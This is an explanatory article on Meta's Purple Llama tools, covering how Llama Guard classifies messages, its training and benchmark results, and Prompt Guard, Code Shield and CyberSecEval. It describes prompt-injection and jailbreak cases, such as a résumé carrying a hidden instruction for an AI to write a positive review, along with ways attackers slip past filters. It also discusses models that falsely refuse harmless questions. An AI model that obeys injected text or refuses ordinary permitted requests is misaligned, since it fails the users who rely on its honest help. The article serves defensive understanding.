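# Llama Guard and Purple Llama: Meta's System-Level Approach to Safety

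## Open weights, refusals and the two places where safety can sit

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Meta released successive versions between February 2023 and April 2025. Through its Purple Llama project, Meta has published safety tools since December 2023 for developers who build products on these models. The best known is Llama Guard, a separate language model that labels messages safe or unsafe. Developers can use it to block harmful questions before they reach the chat model and harmful answers before they reach the user. Meta describes this as a system-level approach, in which the chat model is one component of a product and other components provide part of the protection.

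During the same years, Meta also trained its chat models to refuse fewer requests. The new tools may have made this possible, or the two changes may have only coincided. Distinguishing between these explanations requires defining a few terms.

### Weights, refusals and two error rates

A language model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download Llama's weights and run the model on their own machines, which makes Llama an open-weight model. Meta usually calls it "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of that term, disputes the label because the licence forbids certain uses. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can put a filter in front of the model, change the filter at any time, or cut off a customer. Meta can't do any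 of this to a copy of Llama that someone has already downloaded. Those decisions pass to the deployer, the person or company that runs the model and offers it to users.

Meta releases most Llama models in two forms. The pretrained form continues whatever text it receives. The instruct form is trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and it also learns to refuse during this training. Meta (2024) trained Llama 3 on examples of safe and helpful responses to risky prompts, had people rate its answers, and then repeated the tests to see what had improved. The model's default behaviour is the result of this training, before a deployer adds any instructions or filters.

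A model can refuse a question it should answer, which is called a false refusal. Meta gives the example of "How do I kill a computer program?", which a model should answer, and "How do I kill my neighbor?", which it should not. A model that has learned to react too strongly to the word "kill" refuses both. Developers had complained to Meta about false refusals in Llama 2. Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones are called borderline prompts, and testers collect them.

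Two rates measure these errors. The violation rate (VR) is the share of test prompts for which the model's reply breaks the safety policy. If testers send 400 harmful requests and 12 of the replies break the policy, the VR is 12/400, or 3%. The false refusal rate (FRR) is the share of harmless test prompts that the model wrongly declines. If testers send 250 harmless but borderline prompts and the model declines 20, the FRR is 20/250, or 8%.

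Neither number means much without the other, since a model that refuses everything has a VR of 0% and an FRR of 100%. Testers measure FRR on borderline prompts, which they choose because they are hard. Most of what people ask a chatbot is far from borderline, so an FRR of 8% does not mean that a product refuses 8% of its ordinary users' questions.

### One request on its way through a system

Model-level safety is safe behaviour trained into the chat model, including refusals. System-level safety is protection added around the model. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), a handbook for developers, assigns to the system level the measures that depend most on context and on how users interact with the product.

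Suppose a user asks an assistant how to steal money from a boss, an example Meta uses for its own product. The deployer's software first sends the message to an input filter, a guard classifier such as Llama Guard. If the classifier labels the message unsafe, the software can stop there, and the chat model never receives the question. Meta's *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, a September 2023 account of the company's own assistants, describes this as interception, with the software returning a pre-written safety response in place of the potentially violating one. In another arrangement, which Meta described in April 2024, the classifier detects the prompt and the model replies, as it was trained to do, that it can't provide guidance on breaking the law.

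If the input filter misses the request, perhaps because the user presented it as a scene in a heist novel, the request reaches the chat model, where model-level safety applies. If the training works, the model writes a refusal for this conversation. That refusal may fit the situation better than a stock sentence could, for instance by offering to write the scene without a working method.

If the training fails, the model drafts an answer. Before the user sees the draft, the software passes it to an output filter, a guard classifier applied to the reply. The disguise helps the user less against this filter, because instructions for falsifying expense claims look much the same whatever story came before them. If the filter catches the draft, the software discards it and the user gets a stock sentence again. The user may not be able to tell whether the question or the answer triggered the block.

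A harmful answer therefore reaches the user only if the input filter, the chat model and the output filter all fail. But a harmless question such as "How do I kill a computer program?" also gets an answer only if all three let it pass. So adding filters that can only block, without changing the model, can't raise the violation rate or lower the false refusal rate. In the invented example, if the filters catch 8 of the model's 12 violations, the system's violation rate falls from 3% to 1%. If they also block 10 harmless prompts that the model would have answered, the false refusal rate rises from 8% to 12%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the product. Someone who downloads the instruct model and runs it without filters has only the model's own refusals.

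### Why Meta divides the work

Meta proposed layered safety before it released a guard model. Its *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), published with Llama 2, argued that some measures taken early in development can harm a model's later performance and safety, and that developers may handle some risks better at a later point. For example, if a developer filters too much unsafe text out of the training data, the model may not recognise unsafe content when a user brings it up. By April 2024, Meta had refined this argument into a distinction between measures that work only when the model's provider applies them and those that work only when the developer applies them in a specific application.

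Choosing the pretraining text is the provider's job. Meta removed data from sources known to contain a lot of personal information about private individuals, and a deployer who receives the finished weights cannot change that choice. Most organisations cannot afford to pretrain a model from scratch, as Meta noted when explaining why it was releasing the models.

The argument for leaving other measures to developers is that Meta cannot know how its models will be used. The same weights may end up in a homework helper for children or in a clinic. Meta notes in the 2024 guide that sexually suggestive terms can also be medical vocabulary, so a blocklist that suits the homework helper would block words the clinic needs. Laws and standards also differ by region and industry.

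Developers also have to balance caution against helpfulness. Meta's example in the guide is a policy against helping with scams and a user who asks how a Ponzi scheme works. Refusing is arguably the most cautious response, and a complete answer is the most helpful one. A model that blocks more unwanted content also blocks more innocent questions, such as those from someone trying to avoid identity theft. Meta calls avoiding such trade-offs "probably impossible" and leaves the decision to developers, who know their audience. It still advises them to filter all inputs and outputs under guidelines made for the application, and adds on its current page for these tools, *Llama Protections*, that no single guardrail will prevent every risk.

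Meta compares the model to a car engine. An engine can't get anyone very far by itself, and the manufacturer who builds a car around it adds brakes, airbags and seatbelts, with different parts for a truck and a race car. The analogy works well for showing why safeguards should vary with the product, but less well for showing who adds them, because a deployer can download the model and release it without any.

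The provider and developer roles are also less distinct than the argument suggests. Developers can train the weights further, and Meta encourages them to do so for their own domains, so they partly control model-level safety too. Meta also deploys its own models. When it built its assistant, Meta AI, on Llama 3, it did more fine-tuning and put filters on both prompts and responses. People who use Meta AI may therefore have quite different protection from people who use another company's chatbot built on the same Llama 3 release.

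### The launch of Purple Llama

When Llama 2 came out in July 2023, its system-level safety consisted largely of advice. Meta (2023) released the weights with the first Responsible Use Guide and an acceptable use policy, but no guard model built to go with Llama. For filters, the guide pointed developers to the content-filtering service of Microsoft's Azure cloud, a public list of offensive words, and an older research classifier for sensitive topics.

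That changed on 7 December 2023 with Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023). The name comes from cybersecurity, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, a blue team defends it, and a purple team does both. Meta argued that generative AI needs the same combination. The first release included CyberSec Eval for the attacking side and Llama Guard for the defence. CyberSec Eval tested how often a language model suggests insecure code and how readily it complies with requests to help in a cyberattack. Meta reported that its first tests had found meaningful risks of both kinds. Llama Guard was a ready-made classifier for inputs and outputs that developers could download and, in Meta's plan, adapt to their own needs. Meta promised permissive licences for the project's components, covering both research and commercial use.

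Meta's stated aim was to "level the playing field" for developers. A large company can train its own safety classifier, as Meta had done for its assistants, but a small one may lack the data and staff. Meta also faced outside pressure. Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023) placed the launch in the context of the White House's calls for stronger safety efforts, and noted that critics thought the Llama 2 guide was not enough to manage misuse of an open model. Joseph Spisak, Meta's director of product management for generative AI, told Axios that there was "no real ground truth" yet on how to evaluate such models.

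Purple Llama answered only part of that criticism. It gave well-meaning developers a filter to install, where before they had mostly had guidance. But someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to install a filter, so the only obstacle Meta leaves them is the refusals trained into the weights.

### Releases and their safety tools

From Llama 3 onward, Meta presented new chat models and safety tools together. It announced the July 2024 tools in *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) and the September 2024 tools in *Llama 3.2* (2024). For Llama 4, it made two announcements, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) and, later the same month, *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025).

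| Date | Model release | Safety tools |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | Responsible Use Guide and acceptable use policy; no guard model |
| 7 December 2023 | None | Purple Llama begins: Llama Guard, CyberSec Eval |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) | Llama Guard 2, Code Shield, updated CyberSecEval |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 (up to 405 billion parameters) | Llama Guard 3, Prompt Guard, CyberSecEval 3 |
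| 25 September 2024 | Llama 3.2 (small models and models that accept images) | Llama Guard 3 11B Vision, Llama Guard 3 1B |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Existing Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and CyberSecEval lines |
| 29 April 2025 | No new Llama 4 model | Llama Guard 4, Prompt Guard 2, LlamaFirewall, CyberSecEval 4 |

Code Shield filters insecure code out of a model's suggestions. Prompt Guard checks for jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to override a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions placed in untrusted text, such as a web page, to make the model follow them. LlamaFirewall coordinates several of these tools.

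Meta mostly extended its guard models to match new abilities in its chat models. Llama 3.1 added languages, and Llama Guard 3 covered eight of them. When Llama 3.2 began to accept images, Meta released a guard that could check images in prompts. For the small models meant for phones, it also shrank a version of Llama Guard from 2,858 to 438 megabytes so that it would fit on the device. From July 2024, Meta also built a safety layer into its reference system, the example software that shows developers how to assemble a product. Developers get Llama Guard if they start from that software, but not if they take only the chat model's weights.

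The timing slipped with Llama 4. Meta released Scout and Maverick, which accept both text and images, 24 days before it announced Llama Guard 4, a single classifier for both. Meta recommended its safeguards by name on the day it released the models, and developers could still use the older guards in the meantime. Llama 4 is the last of the series, as Meta has since moved its own chatbots to a newer family of models called Muse.

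## How Llama Guard decides whether a message is unsafe

Meta built Llama Guard by further training the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, solely to classify messages. It receives a conversation and a written policy, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it also lists the policy categories that the message violates. In *Llama Guard* (2023), Inan, Upasani and colleagues explain that they chose the smallest model mainly because it is the easiest and cheapest to run. Cost matters because a deployer who checks both questions and answers has to run the filter twice for every exchange.

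### Why Meta built a new kind of filter

The simplest filter, a list of forbidden words, would block an exchange about how to "kill" a process in Linux if the list included "kill". Over-cautious chat models make the same mistake, but Llama Guard passes such an exchange in a demonstration by Meta. Word lists also miss harmful messages such as "Tell your grandmother that the bank needs her PIN", which contains no word that anyone would think to forbid.

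Moderation APIs, online services that run a trained classifier on text sent by a developer's software, are a more capable alternative. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google each offered one in 2023, and Google's, the Perspective API, was designed mainly for hostile comments on websites. These classifiers respond to the meaning of a sentence, but Inan and colleagues found them a poor fit for chatbots. None treated a user's message differently from an assistant's, although users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it. Developers could not change the policy each one enforced or retrain the classifiers, which ran only on the provider's servers. The underlying models were also small.

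Meta addresses these complaints by putting the policy in Llama Guard's prompt and releasing the model's weights. Others have since taken up the idea, including OpenAI, whose *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* covers downloadable models that classify text against a policy the developer supplies.

### The four parts of the prompt

Each time Llama Guard runs, the deployer's software assembles a prompt with four parts. The first is the policy, a numbered list of categories with a description of each. The second is the task, which is to check either the user's messages or the assistant's. The third is the conversation. The fourth is the output format, which is "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the numbers of the violated categories on the second.

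The original policy had six categories, which Meta numbered O1 to O6: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, and self-harm. For each, the policy lists what an assistant should not do and what it can do. Under criminal planning, for example, the assistant should not help people plan a theft, but it can explain how crimes are committed if the explanation is not detailed enough to serve as a roadmap.

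Inan and colleagues illustrate the task with a short exchange in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant tells them to go to the zoo and steal one. To check the user's message, the software gives Llama Guard only the question. Nothing in the policy forbids asking how to buy an animal, so the correct output is "safe". To check the assistant's message, the software gives Llama Guard both the question and the answer, because the answer makes little sense alone. The answer suggests theft, so the correct output is "unsafe", followed on the next line by O3, the code for criminal planning.

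An input filter alone would have let this exchange through, because the user's question was harmless and the crime first came up in the chat model's reply.

The same classifier checks both user messages and assistant replies, so the developer doesn't have to train or store two models. To switch from checking messages to checking replies, the software changes "User" to "Agent" (the prompt's word for the assistant) in the task instructions and adds the assistant's reply.

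### From a probability to a decision

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before producing each token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In the first Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the first token of the output determines the verdict. A deployer can read that token's probability instead of waiting for the text.

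If *u* is the model's raw score for "unsafe" and *s* its raw score for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" relative to the two options is:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{u}}{e^{u} + e^{s}}$$

Suppose a message has *u* = 1.2 and *s* = 2.0. Then *p* is 3.32 / (3.32 + 7.39), or 0.31. The deployer chooses the threshold at which a message is blocked. At 0.5, which Meta uses in its own tests, this message passes. A homework helper for children might use 0.25, which would block the message with the same weights and policy. The lower threshold misses fewer unsafe messages but wrongly blocks more safe ones.

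In practice, the threshold gives less control than this suggests. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) plotted how confident several guard models were in their labels on a public set of prompts in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. For Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3, most predictions had a confidence between 90% and 100%. Few messages therefore have a probability near 0.3, like the one in the example, and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 changes the decision only for messages that score between those two values.

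Llama Guard's labels are right less often than its confidence scores imply. Liu and colleagues found that the gap between confidence and accuracy on seven sets of prompts averaged 28.5 percentage points for the first Llama Guard and 16.1 for Llama Guard 3. On model replies the gap did not shrink, averaging 22.7 points for the first version and 24.0 for Llama Guard 3. A score of 0.95 therefore does not mean a 95% chance that the message is unsafe, and deployers have to find a workable threshold by testing the classifier on messages from their own product.

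Llama Guard can also score a message for one category at a time. If the policy in the prompt contains only the section on self-harm, the probability of "unsafe" becomes a score for self-harm alone. A deployer can repeat this for each category and set separate thresholds, but this requires running the model once per category.

Developers also score replies with a different kind of model, called a reward model. They train it on people's judgements of which of two replies is better, then use its scores during a chat model's training to steer it towards replies that people prefer. A reward model can give a reply a lower score for being unhelpful or badly written, but Llama Guard is trained to ignore those qualities. If the assistant had declined to discuss tigers at all, its answer would have been useless but safe. Llama Guard also works on individual messages after the chat model has been trained,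 without changing that model's weights.

### Training the classifier to follow the policy it is given

Inan and colleagues took their training prompts from a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected to study harmful conversations. They kept only the first message of each conversation and had Meta's Llama models write new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team then labeled each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe and assigned each a category.

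This produced 13,997 pairs of prompts and replies. The researchers used about three quarters of them for training and kept the rest for testing. In total, 6,769 prompts and 7,447 replies were labeled unsafe, so at least 678 pairs must combine a safe prompt with an unsafe reply, as in the tiger exchange. The unsafe categories are very uneven in size. Criminal planning has 3,915 prompts, while self-harm has only 89 across training and testing combined.

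If every training example about theft is labeled "unsafe", a model can learn to label theft unsafe while ignoring the policy text. If a deployer later deleted the theft category from the policy, the model would still label theft unsafe. To prevent this, the researchers altered the training examples in three ways.

In some copies of the training examples, Meta's researchers removed a random number of categories that the example did not violate from the policy, and kept the label. Advice to steal a tiger, for example, is still "unsafe" if the policy loses its sections on sexual content and weapons. In other copies, they removed every category that the example did violate and changed the label to "safe". The tiger advice is therefore "safe" under a policy without criminal planning. Because the same words have different labels under different policies, the model can only get both right by using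 the policy. The researchers also shuffled the category numbers so that the model can't simply memorise that crime is O3. If criminal planning comes first in the list, the correct output is O1.

Training took only 500 steps, roughly one pass through the data, on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Most of Llama Guard's language ability comes from Llama 2, and the additional training teaches it to give consistent verdicts. Without this training, Llama 2 7B produced malformed text when the researchers asked it to classify messages.

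### The results in 2023

Inan and colleagues reported their main results as AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags. Both change with the threshold for flagging a message. AUPRC summarises them over all thresholds, so it measures how well the classifier ranks unsafe messages above safe ones.

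Suppose the classifier scores four messages, giving the two unsafe ones 0.97 and 0.31 and the two safe ones 0.80 and 0.02. At a threshold of 0.9, it correctly flags one message, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. To catch the second unsafe message, the deployer has to lower the threshold below 0.31, which also flags the safe message at 0.80. Recall rises to 1, but precision falls to 2/3. Averaging the precision at the two points where an unsafe message is caught gives an AUPRC of about 0.83, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking.

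| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test set, user prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's test set, model replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The first two rows favor Llama Guard, since Meta's red team labelled that test set under the same policy as the training data. More than half of its unsafe prompts fall under criminal planning, which is not among the eleven categories of OpenAI's service. At a threshold of 0.5, OpenAI's service caught only 25% of the unsafe prompts, largely because it wasn't built to detect most of them. A random ranking would score about 0.48 on this test set, the share of its prompts that are unsafe, so that is effectively the baseline.

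The other two sets are fairer tests. OpenAI's moderation set contains 1,680 prompts labelled under OpenAI's own policy, and Llama Guard scored within 0.01 of OpenAI's classifier without training on any of them. ToxicChat contains about 10,000 samples from real conversations between people and chatbots. Llama Guard scored highest of the three classifiers on this set, which none of them had trained on. Its score of 0.626 is far below its score on Meta's own test set, but the two aren't directly comparable because AUPRC depends on how common unsafe messages are in each set.

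Inan and colleagues used OpenAI's set to test whether a developer could adapt Llama Guard by changing its prompt. With Meta's six categories in the prompt, it scored 0.837. Replacing them with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions raised the score to 0.847. Adding two to four examples per category, some unsafe and some borderline but safe, raised it to 0.872, above OpenAI's 0.856.

The gain from examples is useful and requires no training. The first step, from 0.837 to 0.847, is weaker evidence that the classifier follows a new policy, because Llama Guard did almost as well with the wrong policy as with the right one. This is probably because the two policies agree on most messages. If so, a test scored only on "safe" and "unsafe" can't show much about whether the model is using the policy text. Performance was lower when the researchers scored each category separately. They attributed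 this to the mismatch between the taxonomies, since Llama Guard's policy puts hate and violence in one category and OpenAI's separates them.

Meta's researchers also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, by giving it a policy in a prompt, with no special training. GPT-4 caught 94.7% of the unsafe prompts in Meta's test set, while Llama Guard, a much smaller model, caught 86.4%. But 28% of the messages GPT-4 flagged were safe, compared with 12% for Llama Guard. False alarms matter to a company because they can lead it to turn away paying customers.

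Inan and colleagues listed several other weaknesses. All the additional training data was in English, and the classifier might misjudge messages that require knowledge Llama 2 lacks. Because Llama Guard is a language model, someone could also write a message containing instructions aimed at the classifier. These findings apply to the original Llama Guard, which Meta has since replaced three times.

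### From Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4

In April 2024 Meta replaced its own six categories with a taxonomy from MLCommons, a nonprofit organisation of companies and universities. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) contains 13 hazard categories. Five concern crimes and weapons: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. The others are hate, suicide and self-harm, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation, and sexual content. Over ten weeks, the working group developed the list, interviewing 12 experts from civil society and reviewing more than 25 existing taxonomies. It prioritised hazards that are widely recognised as illegal or that pose a heightened risk to individuals or society.

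A shared list also makes results easier to compare, because a classifier tends to do best on tests labelled under its own policy. Meta hoped other developers would adopt the same standard.

The model card *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) describes a second version, built on Llama 3 8B, that covers 11 of the 13 categories. It omits elections and defamation because a classifier can't judge them from the text alone. For example, a claim about a politician is defamatory only if it is false, and a model without access to current facts can't check that.

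The Llama Team also made the training examples harder by having Llama 2 70B write new policy descriptions that flipped the correct labels of existing examples. Deleting categories, as in the first version, teaches the classifier to check which categories are present, while rewriting their descriptions teaches it to use the wording as well. In the tiger case, the new description might limit the crime section to violent crime, which would make the advice to steal the animal "safe".

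Meta released Llama Guard 3 in July 2024. According to the model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the classifier is built on Llama 3.1 8B, covers all 13 hazards, and works in English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. It restores the elections and defamation categories, although Meta still advises developers to use more complex systems where those categories are important.

Meta added a fourteenth category of its own, code interpreter abuse. A code interpreter lets a chat model run the programs it writes, and a user might try to make it crash the computer or break out of the protected environment where the code runs. Llama Guard 2 had no training for this, and in Meta's tests it flagged 67% of the harmless examples, compared with 12.5% for Llama Guard 3. To reduce false alarms more generally, Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on harmless prompts that chat models tend to refuse.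 In a separate measurement, attaching Llama Guard 3 to Llama 3 led to fewer violations but more false refusals.

Meta released two variants in September 2024. *Llama-Guard-3-1B* is a smaller text classifier built on Llama 3.2 1B, with the 13 MLCommons categories and no code category. The other variant accepts one image together with English text. Meta's *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card* reports that it caught 92% of unsafe replies but only 62% of unsafe prompts. Meta says this is because prompts with images are often ambiguous. If a user sends a photograph of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", whether the question is safe depends on which object they mean. The chat model's reply usually makes that clear, so Meta recommends checking the reply in such cases.

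Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, combines the text and image classifiers in one model with 12 billion parameters. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, which has layers that each contain sixteen specialised blocks, called experts, a router that chooses among them for each token, and one shared expert that processes every token. Meta removed the routers and the specialised experts, kept the shared ones, and trained the remaining model as a classifier. According to Meta's model card, reproduced in project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model fits on a single graphics processor and accepts several images at once. The text accompanying an image should be in English, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

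| Version | Date | Built on | Categories | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 6, Meta's own | Text, English |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 11 of 13 from MLCommons | Text, mainly English |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 13, plus code interpreter abuse | Text, eight languages |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | September 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | Text |
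| Llama Guard 3 11B Vision | September 2024 | Llama 3.2 11B | 13 | English text with one image |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12B | 13, plus code interpreter abuse | Text, eight languages; English text with several images |

Meta's figures show each version improving on the one before. They also show how much a score depends on the test. Meta built a new test set for each release and usually reported F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

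| Version | F1 on Meta's test at release | F1 on Meta's test for the next version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (replies) | 0.884 | 0.665 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.915 | 0.877 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (English replies) | 0.939 | about 0.53 |
| Llama Guard 4 (English replies) | 0.61 | None |

The Llama Team attributes the first drop to the change from six categories to eleven, which the original model wasn't trained on. Giving a classifier a longer list of hazards evidently doesn't replace training it on them. The original flagged 2.7% of safe messages on that test, compared with 4.0% for its successor, so its lower F1 must come from missing more unsafe messages.

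The third drop is the largest, and Meta doesn't explain it. Part of the reason may be that the 2025 figures weight every category equally, so a rare and difficult category counts as much as a common one. A deployer who chose Llama Guard 3 for its F1 of 0.939 would have overestimated how well it performs on a harder test. On that test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe English replies and flagged 11% of safe ones. Across the seven other languages, it caught 43% of unsafe replies, slightly fewer than Llama Guard 3 did.

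### The policy choices inside a taxonomy

Each hazard category depends on someone's judgment about what counts as a violation. The self-harm rule in the first Llama Guard is the clearest example. If a person expresses or implies an intent to harm themselves, Inan and colleagues count any reply without links to appropriate health resources as a violation, "even if entirely supportive".

Suppose a user writes that they want to hurt themselves, and the assistant replies that it is sorry they are in so much pain and asks whether they would like to talk about it. Under the 2023 policy, this reply is unsafe because it does not include a helpline or other source of help. A filter that looks only for harmful words could not enforce this rule, because the violation is something the reply leaves out.

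Meta dropped the requirement four months later. From Llama Guard 2 onwards, the category covers replies that "enable, encourage, or endorse" intentional self-harm, which is the MLCommons wording. The supportive reply does none of these, so it is safe under the later policies, although the danger to the user is the same.

There is a reasonable case for each version. A chatbot can't visit someone or call an ambulance, so it is sensible to require it to direct people to those who can. But an output filter enforces this rule by replacing the reply with a stock message, and someone who has just disclosed something painful may then stop talking. A filter also has to identify who is in danger. Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026), who work largely at the digital health company Sword Health, argue that general-purpose safeguards often fail to distinguish the kind of disclosure people make in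 therapy from a real crisis, so they developed their own risk taxonomy with psychologists. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that develops industry guidance, found that companies still do not agree on how to identify suicidal thoughts or how to respond appropriately.

Small differences in wording can matter just as much. The controlled substances category in the 2023 paper includes alcohol and tobacco, and covers helping people to produce, transfer or consume these substances "illegally". Meta's published prompt for developers omits "illegally" from its rule on consumption so, read literally, it forbids an assistant from recommending a wine to go with dinner. The MLCommons taxonomy removes the problem by covering only drug crimes.

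Under the later Llama Guard policies, a reply that contains specialised medical, legal or financial advice is a violation. *AILuminate* (2025), the next version of the MLCommons standard, accepts such advice if the reply includes a disclaimer and suggests consulting a professional. It also classes specialised advice and sexual content as context-dependent hazards, which developers may leave out of a test where they are not relevant. If a clinic uses Llama Guard with its default policy, the classifier could block the answers the clinic built its assistant to give.

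Meta leaves these decisions to the deployer. It states that the original taxonomy does not necessarily reflect its internal policies, and in its current documentation it invites developers to rewrite the category descriptions. The clinic can delete the specialised-advice category. A deployer who prefers the 2023 rule on self-harm can copy it into the prompt, but should test whether the classifier applies it, because Meta trained the later versions on labels that follow the newer definition.

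## The rest of Purple Llama: Prompt Guard, Code Shield and CyberSecEval

Llama Guard looks for harmful content, whatever policy a deployer gives it, but some attacks on AI products contain none. For example, a recruiter might ask an assistant to review a candidate's résumé on a web page that includes an instruction for any AI model to write a positive review. If the model follows the instruction, the recruiter gets a favourable report on a weak candidate. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) uses a case like this to illustrate prompt injection.

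A request for a positive review isn't violent, hateful or illegal, so a content filter has no reason to block it. The problem is that the recruiter wanted an honest assessment, and the model followed the candidate's instructions instead. Content safety mostly concerns users who ask for something harmful, but here the user is the victim. In *About LlamaFirewall*, Meta now separates tools that filter toxic content from tools that protect an application, such as an assistant that writes code or operates other software.

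### Willison's criticism of the launch

Meta did not make this distinction clear when it launched Purple Llama. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the launch material mentioned prompt injection only once, in the Responsible Use Guide, which described it as involving "attempts to circumvent content restrictions". That is closer to a description of a jailbreak, because a prompt injection may not seek forbidden content, as in the example of the candidate with the doctored résumé.

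Willison also thought that preventing prompt injections mattered far more than the two risks covered by the first CyberSecEval, insecure code and help with cyberattacks. He suspected that Meta had written so little about injections because, like everyone else, it had no idea how to fix them.

Meta corrected the description four months later. Bhatt and colleagues explain that an application puts the developer's trusted instructions into the same input as untrusted text from users or third parties, and the model may follow the untrusted part. The user types that text in a direct injection, while in an indirect injection it arrives in a document, as it did with the résumé.

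The researchers compare this to SQL injection, an older attack in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, so developers have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from other text. Bhatt and colleagues called the problem largely unsolved, which fits Willison's hunch.

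### Prompt Guard

Meta released its first filter for these attacks, Prompt Guard, in July 2024. It made the classifier by further training mDeBERTa, a small open model from Microsoft. Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Llama Guard 3, so it is practical to run on every document an application reads.

Prompt Guard classifies text without needing a written policy. The deployer's software passes it a piece of text and gets back the label "jailbreak", "injection" or "benign". The sample injection in Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* is a polite request to recommend one product over all others.

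Meta's 2024 results depend heavily on the test:

| Test set | Attacks detected | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from the same sources as the training data | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Injections from the same sources as the training data | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| Jailbreaks from a separate collection | 97.5% | 3.9% |
| Jailbreaks translated into other languages | 91.5% | 5.3% |
| Indirect injections from CyberSecEval | 71.4% | 1.0% |

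The first two rows show how well the classifier recognises attacks resembling those it trained on. For the last row, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) used injections covering a wide range of techniques, with similar injection-free texts as the harmless examples. The detection rate was 28.5 percentage points lower than on the familiar jailbreaks.

Part of that gap comes from the threshold Meta chose. Prompt Guard scores a randomly chosen injection from this test higher than a randomly chosen harmless text 99.6% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught most of the missed injections while raising the false alarm rate by a few percentage points. Deployers can't count on the same result elsewhere, because real web pages differ from the test's harmless texts.

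For an application that reads web pages, a detection rate of 71.4% means that about two in seven injections reach the model. If an attacker posts five differently worded injections, and each has an independent 28.6% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.714⁵, or 81%. The model may still ignore an injection that reaches it. Meta argues that the filter and the model's training complement each other, because less motivated attackers reuse common phrases that are easy to detect, and elaborate prompts that defeat the training also tend to be easier to spot. That argument is weaker for the résumé, where the injected line is short and polite.

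Long texts are also more likely to trigger false alarms. Prompt Guard can process only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer texts and scan the pieces in parallel. A 5,000-token page makes ten pieces, so if each harmless piece has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the filter will flag almost one harmless page in ten.

Wan and colleagues still recommend scanning every third-party document, because they consider indirect injections the largest realistic security risk for these applications. They let developers decide whether to scan messages that users type themselves. They also advise developers to train Prompt Guard further on examples from their own application before using it.

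### Code Shield

Prompt Guard checks a model's input, while Code Shield checks the code the model writes. Code Shield uses static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it. For example, if a model writes code that pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command, a rule can detect the flaw from the code alone.

The rules come from the Insecure Code Detector, which Meta built for the first CyberSecEval. *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes 189 patterns that correspond to 50 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. The detector covered eight programming languages. Meta's July 2024 description of Code Shield gave the number of languages as seven, and Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* now gives it as eight.

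Speed is important because a programmer is waiting for the suggestion. According to Wan and colleagues, a quick first scan takes about 60 milliseconds and is enough in 90% of cases. If it finds something suspicious, Code Shield runs a more thorough scan, which takes about 300 milliseconds. It can then block the code or respond in another way, depending on how the developer configures it. Meta said in April 2024 that its teams had used the tool with an internal coding model to prevent tens of thousands of potentially insecure suggestions that year.

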